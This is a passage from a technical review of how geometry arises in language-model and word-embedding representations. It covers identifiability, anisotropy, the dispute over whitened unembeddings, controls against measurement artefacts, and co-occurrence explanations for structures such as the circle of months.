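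The proof covers only matrices that stretch each coordinate separately. More general matrices are harder to rule out. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens, requiring every unembedding to have length one imposes 128,256 conditions on about 8.4 million free numbers, so most of the freedom would remain. Fixing the length of the context vectors removes more of it because there are far more contexts than tokens.

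The final normalisation in a language model gives every context vector the same length, but most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Doubling a gain and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding leaves all predictions unchanged, so the predictions don't determine the cosines between context vectors after the gain. Before the gain, the vectors all lie on a sphere. If the contexts are varied enough, the only matrices that keep them there are rotations and reflections, which preserve cosines. Two such models with exactly equal predictions would therefore have the same cosines between contexts before the gain.

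This advantage disappears when the predictions are nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues' shuffle keeps the length of every vector the same, so normalisation doesn't exclude it. It also keeps the sum of squares the same, so a penalty on that sum doesn't favour "Tuesday" over "pepper" as the neighbour of "Monday".

### Freedom in the hidden layers

The linear identifiability theorem covers only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends a version of it to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, and the layers above some point neither stretch nor shrink distances much, then the activations at that point must be nearly the same, up to rotation, reflection and shifting. The match is closer when the upper layers distort distances less.

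It is hard to test whether a network meets this condition, and there is reason to doubt that a next-token predictor does. Two texts with the same next-token probabilities must have the same context vector, however different their activations were in lower layers. Layers that bring distinct points together shrink the distances between them, and the condition limits how much distances can shrink.

Without such a condition, hidden geometry can vary almost without restriction. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. For an input x, the hidden activation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁, and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, changes the hidden activations but not the output. In one task, the network had to learn where several items belonged in a hierarchy. Some weights solved the task perfectly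 while the items' hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant. In other solutions, items close together in the hierarchy also had similar activations.

They then looked for a practical advantage that would single out the orderly solutions. An elephant-shaped solution can perform equally well on new data, so generalisation doesn't distinguish them. Robustness to input noise doesn't either, because it depends on the product W₂W₁ and not on how that product is split between the layers.

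Noise in the weights does make a difference. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²) / 2P

where X holds the P training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. All solutions that minimise this sum have the same geometry up to rotation and reflection, and the training data determine it. In the hierarchy task, this geometry reflects the hierarchy.

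Braun and colleagues found similar results in simulations with a nonlinear network. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image. They also expanded trained networks in ways that preserved the output exactly, for example by adding neurons with no effect on it. Most of the expanded networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise disturbed their weights. If training favours weights that tolerate small errors, an orderly geometry could arise this way without a term for it in the loss. However, the analysis describes the solutions that exist and doesn't show which of them gradient descent finds.

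Theiss and colleagues, whose XOR networks computed one function with very different geometries, give a fuller account of the nonlinear case. For networks with one hidden layer, they showed that all the weight changes they considered affect the activations through some combination of adding, duplicating and scaling features, and the inverses of these operations. They then compared a network's geometry with a fixed reference, such as brain recordings, and asked how much the similarity score could vary without changing the network's function. The range widens with every added neuron until it reaches a limit, and for ReLU and similar activation functions the limit doesn't depend on what the network computes. If the test inputs are sufficiently independent, the score can be pushed arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 such inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

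This weakens one explanation of why different networks often develop similar geometries, namely that hard tasks have few solutions. Extra neurons add freedom, so the range of possible geometries doesn't have to shrink if developers build larger networks for harder tasks. Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have found every change that preserves a function, and they didn't study changes that involve several layers at once. A deep network may therefore have more freedom than they describe.

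## Telling learned structure from artefacts of measurement

A cosine similarity of 0.3 between two word vectors means little unless we know the typical similarity between unrelated words. Some patterns that look like learned structure also appear among random vectors, and others come from the way researchers process the vectors before measuring them.

### What unrelated vectors look like

In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The dot product adds n small terms that are positive as often as negative, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096, a common width for a language model. At that width, nearly all pairs of random vectors are between 87 and 93 degrees apart.

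Two concepts at right angles therefore need no special explanation. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, which would be strong evidence that two words are related if a researcher had picked them in advance. It is weak evidence if the researcher searched for the closest pair, because Llama 3's vocabulary contains about 8 billion pairs of tokens, and the closest of 8 billion pairs of random vectors would also have a cosine of about 0.1.

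### Anisotropy

Activations in trained models are far from this baseline. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the cosine between random pairs of activations averaged 0.86 in BLOOM-560M and 0.99 in Qwen3-8B. Most vectors point in roughly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. In Qwen3-8B, a cosine of 0.95 between two related sentences would be lower than the average for unrelated ones.

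Suppose each activation is the sum of a vector m that all of them share and an individual part r, and the individual parts are at right angles to m and to each other. If they all have the same length, the cosine between any two activations is

|m|² / (|m|² + |r|²)

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives both lengths for GPT-2, using each token type's average activation. The length of the shared vector grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. The typical distance from it was about 0.8 times its length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 at the last layer. By the formula, two token types with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.61 in the earlier layers and 0.92 in the last.

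The usual remedy is centring, or subtracting the average vector before computing cosines. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average over a large sample is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. The average has to come from a large and varied sample, because centring a few vectors on their own average pushes them apart whatever the model has learned. Any two vectors become exact opposites, and the typical cosine between the vectors for the seven days of the week becomes about −1/6.

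Centring doesn't help if the remaining variation is very uneven. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance, so any measure that favours high-variance directions mostly reflects those two. For this reason, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports IsoScore alongside the average cosine. IsoScore measures how evenly the vectors use all the dimensions, and it doesn't change when every vector shifts by the same amount.

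Holmström and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure can matter. They applied four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages to 21 models. One measure, which uses only the directions that carry most of the variance, gave a score of 0.03 to both the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B, which Meta trained mostly on English. A measure based on nearest neighbours gave XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15. When the researchers trained the models further on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM did clearly better than OPT, in line with the neighbour measure. The neighbour measure was also the only one of the four whose correlation with such transfer (0.90) remained after controls for model size, model family and task.

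Researchers still debate the causes of anisotropy. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, review several proposals, including weight tying, the gradients of rare tokens and attention. They add that anisotropy may not be a defect, since concentrating on a few directions could help a model generalise. In their measurements on Pythia and SmolLM2, the input embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during later training than those of rare tokens. They warn that people may mistake a geometry that largely reflects word frequency and syntax for one that reflects meaning.

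### The dispute over whitened unembeddings

The next-token loss leaves the cosines between unembeddings largely free, so a researcher who wants to interpret angles has to justify a way of measuring them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used a transformation called whitening. If u_y is the unembedding of token y, ū the average unembedding and C the covariance matrix, which records how the unembeddings vary, the whitened vector is

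g_y = C^(−1/2) (u_y − ū)

Whitened vectors vary equally in all directions. Applying the opposite transformation to the context vectors keeps every prediction the same.

They then asked what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to a context vector should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. Adding a vector ℓ changes the log odds of "dog" against "eagle" by ℓ·(g_dog − g_eagle), so this product has to be zero. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues set the length of ℓ_animal so that its squared length equals its dot product with the animal words, and proved that

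ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. The vectors for a set of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a polytope, a solid with one category at each corner.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" predicts that a parent category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The paper tests this on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. It estimates each category's vector from the unembeddings of its words. The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference was close to zero with whitening, as predicted, but not without it.

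Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces these patterns for almost anything. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated things, and again found right angles and polytopes. They got the same result with random, untrained unembeddings. They also expected words for joy to point opposite to the direction for sadness, but found them roughly at right angles to it. That expectation is debatable, because many sentences could continue with either emotion.

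A made-up example shows why nonsense can pass. Take six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length one and are all at right angles. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". The vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. Their dot product is 1/3, and the squared length of the blegg vector is also 1/3, so

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

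Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c, for which this equation fails, whereas the average fits Park and colleagues' definition. The theorem holds even though the categories are meaningless. Gemma's roughly 256,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

The ICLR 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that bear on this objection. One replaces each category's parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. But this is expected for any two unrelated vectors p and w of equal length. The cosine between p and w − p is then about −0.71, because the subtraction puts −p into the difference. The control therefore shows only that a child has something in common with its real parent, which could just be words that appear on both their lists.

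A better control shuffles the unembeddings among the words. The cosines still stayed near zero, so the nested lists were enough to produce the right angles, as with the bleggs. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so that a child's list no longer fell entirely within its parent's. Only the real unembeddings' cosines then stayed near zero. They point out that even a cosine of −0.2 is far from chance in so many dimensions. If the word vectors were all at right angles, the cosine for a child with a quarter of its parent's words would be about −0.16.

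This answers part of the objection. Words for animals share a component that random lists of words lack, and it doesn't depend on which animal words are used to estimate it. The vectors for related categories such as "mammal" and "bird" also had substantial cosines, which disappeared after shuffling. These cosines are stronger evidence than the right angles that related concepts lie close together, because in 2,048 dimensions whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals would be nearly perpendicular to the shared component by default.

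The polytopes are less informative, because four random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a tetrahedron. The stronger prediction is that the words of a category gather near its corner. In Park and colleagues' test, words left out of the estimate lay close to the predicted value on average, but not after shuffling.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) confirmed that the hierarchy is visible in Gemma's unembeddings. Its theory predicts that the directions with the most variance separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Across many small trees of words from WordNet, the real unembeddings matched this prediction much better than shuffled ones, with or without whitening. But a model built only from how often words appear near each other also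 reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. So although comparison with shuffled unembeddings can rule out chance, it can't show that the language model has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

### Concept lattices

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a different structure for concepts. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its vector lies past the threshold along that direction. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. For example, the concept "flies and hunts" includes eagles. It falls under two broader concepts, "flies", which also includes doves, and "hunts", which also includes wolves. Concepts ordered this way form a lattice, in which any two have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation.

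Xiong proves that such a lattice exists for any set of vectors, directions and thresholds. The proof uses only the resulting table of which object has which attribute, and every such table generates a lattice, even one filled in at random. The existence of a lattice would therefore fail Golechha and colleagues' nonsense test. The important question is whether the lattice in a language model matches real categories.

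In Xiong's WordNet experiments with LLaMA3.1-8B, fitted directions recovered the attributes of animals with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.5. A baseline that used simple averages scored 63.7, and a random one 45.3. These results show that the vectors carry information about the attributes, but Xiong reports no control with shuffled labels or an untrained network. An untrained network would be an especially useful control because Xiong represents each object by averaging activations over the tokens of its names, so "tiger shark" and "whale shark" would have related vectors even in a network with random weights. A fitted direction could use that overlap to predict that both live in water.

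### Variance is a poor guide to importance

A geometry can be real and still be misleading about what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two independent yes-or-no properties of its input. One was an easy, linear function and the other a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network generalised perfectly on both, and its last layer read them out in the same way. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%.

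A plot of the main directions of variance showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one. Comparing networks by their patterns of similarities was also misleading. A network that computed both properties looked much like one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look especially similar to each other.

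This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which can spread its variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. Two contexts in a language model could therefore have high cosine similarity because they share an easy feature, while differing in one that takes up less variance but determines the next word.

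Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted data without decrypting it, but measuring similarities between the encrypted values reveals nothing useful about the data.

### Controls for a claim about geometry

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's result is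 harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with positive reviews.

To separate learned structure from artefacts, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference as learned. They can test other alternative explanations by randomising a single block of layers, to find out where a structure appears, or by using a partly trained model, to find out when.

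| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same width | High dimension alone produces the pattern. |
| Shuffled labels | The estimation method or overlapping word lists produce it. |
| Untrained network | The architecture or shared words in the inputs produce it. |
| A second measure | A shared direction or a few high-variance directions produce it. |

Suppose a researcher projects the average activations for the seven weekdays onto the two directions with the most variance, without using the names of the days, and they form a ring. If all orders were equally likely, the days would be in calendar order once in 360 cases. For the twelve months, calendar order would occur about once in 20 million cases.

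If the researcher instead trains a linear probe to place the days on a circle, the result will almost certainly be a perfect ring, because a linear map can send seven random vectors in a high-dimensional space to any seven points on a page. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't solve this, because they contain the same seven words. A better test is to leave Wednesday out of the probe's training data and see whether the probe places it between Tuesday and Thursday.

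## How the statistics of text shape the distances between words

Random vectors would almost never put the twelve months in calendar order, so when a trained model's vectors do, the order has to come from the text. Linguistics offers an explanation for this kind of order in the distributional hypothesis, which goes back to Zellig Harris in 1954 and holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. If so, a program can find related words by counting which words appear near each other.

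### Word2vec and the matrix behind it

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, turned this idea into a fast training method. Its best-known version gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. The program collects real pairs of words that occur near each other in the text and adds k random pairs for each real one. Training raises the dot product of one word's centre vector and the other's neighbour vector for real pairs and lowers it for random pairs.

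The resulting dot products depend on a simple statistic, pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(i, j) = log (P_ij / (P_i P_j))

P_ij is the share of all real pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i and P_j are the shares of the two words taken separately. Two words have a PMI of zero if they are neighbours exactly as often as chance predicts. If they are neighbours twice as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 2, about 0.69.

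Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec implicitly factorises the matrix of these PMI values, shifted by a constant. That is, it finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the shifted values. It does this because it treats the dot product as the log odds that a pair is real. Real pairs of i and j occur at the rate P_ij and random ones at the rate k P_i P_j, so the correct log odds are PMI(i, j) − log k.

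A small example shows how this can place two words close to each other even if they never occur together. Suppose a text contains "tea" next to "cup" four times and "coffee" next to "cup" four times, and no other pairs. Counting in both directions gives 16 pairs, and "tea" and "cup" are neighbours twice as often as chance predicts. The PMI is minus infinity for pairs that never occur, so the table has a zero instead, as is common.

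| | tea | coffee | cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| coffee | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| cup | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Vectors with two entries are enough to reproduce this matrix:

| | Vector as centre word | Vector as neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| tea | (0.70, 0) | (0, 0.70) |
| coffee | (0.70, 0) | (0, 0.70) |
| cup | (0, 0.99) | (0.99, 0) |

The centre vector of "tea" and the neighbour vector of "cup" have a dot product of 0.69, as required. "Tea" and "coffee" have the same centre vector, although they never appear together, because they have the same neighbour. "Tea" and "cup" always appear together, but their centre vectors are at right angles. Other factorisations can change that angle, for the reasons Carrington and colleagues gave, but "tea" and "coffee" have the same centre vector in every exact two-dimensional factorisation.

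In real text, no two words have exactly the same neighbours. But word embeddings usually have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they can reproduce only the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence matrix. As a result, words with similar rows get similar vectors.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, went further and calculated both the course of training and the final vectors from the statistics of the text and the training settings. To do this they replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that gives very similar results. The matrix in their solution is

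M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

This is close to the PMI when the association is weak, but it always stays between −2 and 2, even for pairs that never occur. An eigenvector of M is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the solution, each dimension of the embeddings is one eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue, and the model learns these eigenvectors one after another during training.

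In the simplest version of this model, each word has a single vector, and training minimises the squared difference between w_i · w_j and M_ij. Because this loss compares the vectors of two words, their closeness is a literal training target, which it never is under the next-token loss.

### Why the months form a circle

In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues applied this result to the months. In English Wikipedia, how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February have about the same value in M as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes their value in M.

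Let C(d) be the association of two months that are d months apart, counting round the calendar. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is then the row above it moved one place to the right. To find its eigenvectors, we can try a wave that goes round k times in a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) for month j. Multiplying by the matrix gives

Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(j + d)/12) = λ_k cos(2πkj/12), where λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

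The sine terms that appear on the way cancel, because an interval of d months forwards has the same association as one of d months back. So the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is another one with the same eigenvalue λ_k, except when k is 6, where it is zero for every month. If λ_k is positive, month j gets two coordinates proportional to

√λ_k cos(2πkj/12) and √λ_k sin(2πkj/12)

For k = 1, these are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. For k = 2, the points go round a second circle twice, so January and July coincide there. A plot of the two strongest dimensions shows only the first circle. A third dimension adds part of the second circle, which bends the ring into the shape of a Pringles crisp. Researchers call these higher-frequency waves ripples.

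The size of each circle depends on how fast the association fades with the interval. On Wikipedia the fading is close to exponential. If we measure time so that a year has length 2, and the association falls in proportion to exp(−interval/σ), the amplitude of the nth wave is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 0.5, the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 every three months. The first amplitude is then √(1/3.47) ≈ 0.54, the second 0.30 and the third 0.21. The variance along a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the first circle has about 54% of the total variance and the second about 17%. The formula is exact only in the limit of many evenly spaced points, but it is reasonably accurate for twelve months.

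The same reasoning applies to sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years. The theory predicts that years form an open curve whose waves don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the year from the embeddings, since each additional wave makes the estimate more precise.

### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and found the predicted curves for months and for years. The frequencies and relative sizes of the waves matched the predictions, but their absolute sizes usually didn't. One reason is that the theory assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas on Wikipedia about as many are negative as positive. The curve for years also had small kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks. We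 would expect this kind of deviation if co-occurrence shapes the curve.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) ran an independent test on the months, using a smaller sample of Wikipedia with 17 million words. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their association. After alignment, the predicted and actual positions of the months on the first two circles had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

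The theory predicts different shapes for different symmetries, which makes it harder to satisfy than if it predicted only circles. Storan and colleagues studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving two chords up or down by the same amount, or turning both upside down, roughly preserves how often they occur together. The theory therefore predicts a circle of major chords and a circle of minor chords that interleave in the same plane. The chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere. Embeddings from four old astronomy books, with only 131,000 tokens in total, matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55.

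The evidence from language models is less direct. Karkada and colleagues took activations from Gemma 2 2B after prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and plotted them beside the predictions. The months again formed a circle, and the years formed a similar open curve. But some of the structure came from how Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into digits, so years that share most of their digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar activations. For the US states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

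In word embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle of months because it is also a common verb, and the researchers excluded it when they computed the main directions. In Gemma, "May" on its own stays out of place in every layer, but after "The month of the year is" it moves towards its proper position. A table of word pairs can't account for this shift because it has only one entry for both senses of "May".

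### Removing the link between months

If the circle comes from months appearing near other months, it should disappear without those pairs. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set every matrix entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. They left all other entries alone and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, although they edited the matrix rather than the text.

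The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the associations that the researchers had erased. The explanation is the same as for "tea" and "coffee". "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and words such as "beach" and "hurricane" also occur more often with some months than with others. Neighbouring months share many of these associations, so they get similar vectors even without any direct link.

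To check this, the researchers factorised a much smaller matrix containing only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with zeros between the months. This recovered the calendar order, but the same test with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not.

The limited number of dimensions is essential. Pairs of months account for 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, whereas the seasons affect a large number of words. The factorisation can keep only 1,000 patterns, so it keeps the seasonal one, even though this causes errors in the few entries that contradict it. The closeness of "March" and "April" in this experiment is therefore strictly a by-product of fitting the two words' relations to all the other words, because the entry for the pair itself worked against it.

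The test is limited because it changed a matrix for word embeddings and did not retrain a language model. It also left the months' associations with other words intact, whereas deleting whole sentences would have changed them slightly. But Karkada and colleagues cite an earlier study of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" that did delete sentences. The study removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, and word embeddings still completed the analogies.

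### Trees of concepts

A similar argument applies to categories such as "animal" and "bird", which form a tree rather than a ring. Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's tree of concepts tend to occur together more often. For a tree of organisms, they fitted the association between two words at distance d as 1.967 × exp(−1.235 d), so each further step reduces the association by about 71%.

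For example, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" are all at the ends of branches. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart because both are plants, and "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart because both are animals. A plant and an animal are four steps apart. The formula gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0.01 for words four steps apart.

| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
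|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | plants from animals | 1.97 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.01 ≈ 2.11 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | flowers from trees | 1.97 − 0.17 ≈ 1.80 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | birds from fish | 1.97 − 0.17 ≈ 1.80 |

The broad division has the larger eigenvalue whenever close relatives occur together more often than distant ones. Nava and Wyart proved the general version for trees with more levels, and it predicts the coarse-to-fine order they found in Gemma's unembeddings.

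They conclude that the organisation of word embeddings "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This is hard to dispute for a model built from word pairs alone, but less certain for Gemma, because next-token training may also strengthen the tree if that improves predictions. The theory also leaves out ambiguous words, whose place in the tree depends on context.

### From word pairs to next-token prediction

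A language model predicts a word from all the text before it, so a natural way to summarize its training text is a matrix with a row for each possible next word and a column for each context. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) studies what training does with such a matrix. Most of the entries are zero, because only a few words ever follow a given context in the training text.

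Some words never follow a given context in the training text. To give them a probability of exactly zero, the model would need to place their logits infinitely far below the others. Training can therefore bring the loss closer to its lower limit but never reach it, and the gap between the logits of words that follow the context and those that never do keeps growing.

Suppose that only "Sunday" and "Monday" ever follow two contexts. After the first, "Sunday" comes next in 90% of cases, and after the second, "Monday" does. For correct probabilities, the logits of the two days must differ by log 9, or about 2.2, in opposite directions for the two contexts. That difference stays fixed. The part of each context vector that separates both days from all other words keeps growing, and it is the same for the two contexts. If the shared part has length R and the opposite parts have length r, the cosine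 between the contexts is

(R² − r²) / (R² + r²)

The cosine between the two vectors is zero when their shared and differing parts are equally long, and 0.98 when the shared part is ten times as long. In the limit, contexts with the same set of possible next words point in the same direction, whatever the probabilities of those words. This groups many more contexts than minimizing the loss requires, since at a minimum only contexts with identical next-word probabilities have to share a vector.

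Zhao and colleagues also propose a rough rule for contexts that share only some of their possible next words. They subtract the average from each context's column of ones and zeros, then use the cosine between two columns as the prediction. In a vocabulary of 104 words, two contexts with ten possible next words each, five of them shared, would have a cosine of about 0.45.

They tested the theory on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of that size, trained on simplified children's stories with about 400 distinct contexts. The similarities among its context vectors and among its unembeddings closely resembled the predicted ones. The rough rule also worked well for a twelve-layer transformer trained on 100 stories.

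Concepts appear in this matrix too. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) used sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant or animal. The strongest pattern in the matrix separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals such as "dog" from other animals such as "trout". They showed that a version of the model with a squared-error loss learns the stronger patterns first. The progression from coarse to fine matches that in Nava and Wyart's trees, with contexts in place of neighbouring words.

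The theory assumes conditions that large models don't meet. It assumes that training can move each context vector freely, that there are at least as many dimensions as words, and that the loss has almost reached its lower limit. Large models have far fewer dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary. The set of possible next words for a context also depends partly on which text was sampled, because a single odd sentence can add a word to it. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so their sets contain one word and rarely overlap. *Structure Before Collapse* investigates this case.

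### Whether a matching shape has the same cause

Word embedding models have no input except co-occurrence, so their geometry must come from it. The argument that a language model's geometry has the same source relies on the two geometries looking the same. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the derivation of the circle assumed only that the association depends on the interval, and didn't use particular values of C(d). Any other quantity with that symmetry has the same waves as eigenvectors, including one that a model might learn from calendar arithmetic. The relative sizes of the waves are better evidence because they do depend on the values of C(d).

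An even better method is to change the text and retrain the model, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did for numbers in *Convergent Evolution*. In many models, the input embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues found these waves in transformers, other kinds of network and classical word embeddings, as well as in the raw frequencies of the numbers in the text.

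They then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its embedding and scored them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. All the transformers in the table had 300 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, altered in different ways.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
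| Cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The waves survived every alteration, even the last, which destroys all co-occurrence and preserves only each number's frequency. The ability to tell digits apart, however, depended on co-occurrence, both between numbers and words and among numbers. The five models had therefore learned different things, which the waves alone would not have shown. The dependence on co-occurrence is causal evidence, in a language model, for part of the co-occurrence account.

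Co-occurrence alone did not produce high scores, however. Word2vec scored only 29.3 on the same unaltered text. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored near zero until the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's vector, as in a transformer. The transformer's score also depended on the optimiser, at 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW.

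Fu and colleagues also found the same waves in transformers trained from scratch only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. The tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so the model has to add each group separately and carry. Probes could recover the last digit from these models almost perfectly. Since the training data contained no ordinary text, the same geometry can have different causes in different models.

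*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tries to predict the average activation of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at every layer of trained models. It uses each model's own weights but replaces attention with a fixed table. The entries below are average cosines between predicted and actual activations, after centring.

| Replacement for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
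|---|---|---|
| The model's own average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| No context at all | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Co-occurrence does fairly well, but it adds little to what the weights achieve without context. The comparison can't establish how much co-occurrence shaped the geometry, because the weights themselves come from training on text. It does show that word-pair counts are a poor substitute for what attention has learned.

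The same study found that simple averages describe models best early in training. During roughly the first 100 training steps of three Pythia models, replacing attention for frequent tokens with an average that ignores word order barely changed the loss, even though the loss was falling fast. After that, the replacement raised the loss more and more. Co-occurrence could therefore explain the geometry a model first acquires without fully explaining the geometry it ends up with.

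For the months, a similar retraining experiment would be more informative than another comparison of shapes. Fu and colleagues' exchange of numbers could be repeated with months by swapping them between documents before training, so that "December" appears with "ski" no more often than "August" does. If the resulting language model still arranged the months in a circle, seasonal words could not be the circle's only source, and the next step would be to remove sentences that list the months in order.

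## Why gradient descent finds structure that the loss does not require

Training gives two contexts similar vectors if the same words can follow both. But most long contexts occur only once in the training text, with a single next token. Suppose "vase" follows "Mary broke the" in one story and "plate" follows "Tom dropped the" in another. The contexts share no next word, and a model could learn to predict both words without giving the contexts similar vectors. Trained models still represent what such contexts have in common, for example that the next word is probably a rigid object of medium size.

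### Neural collapse

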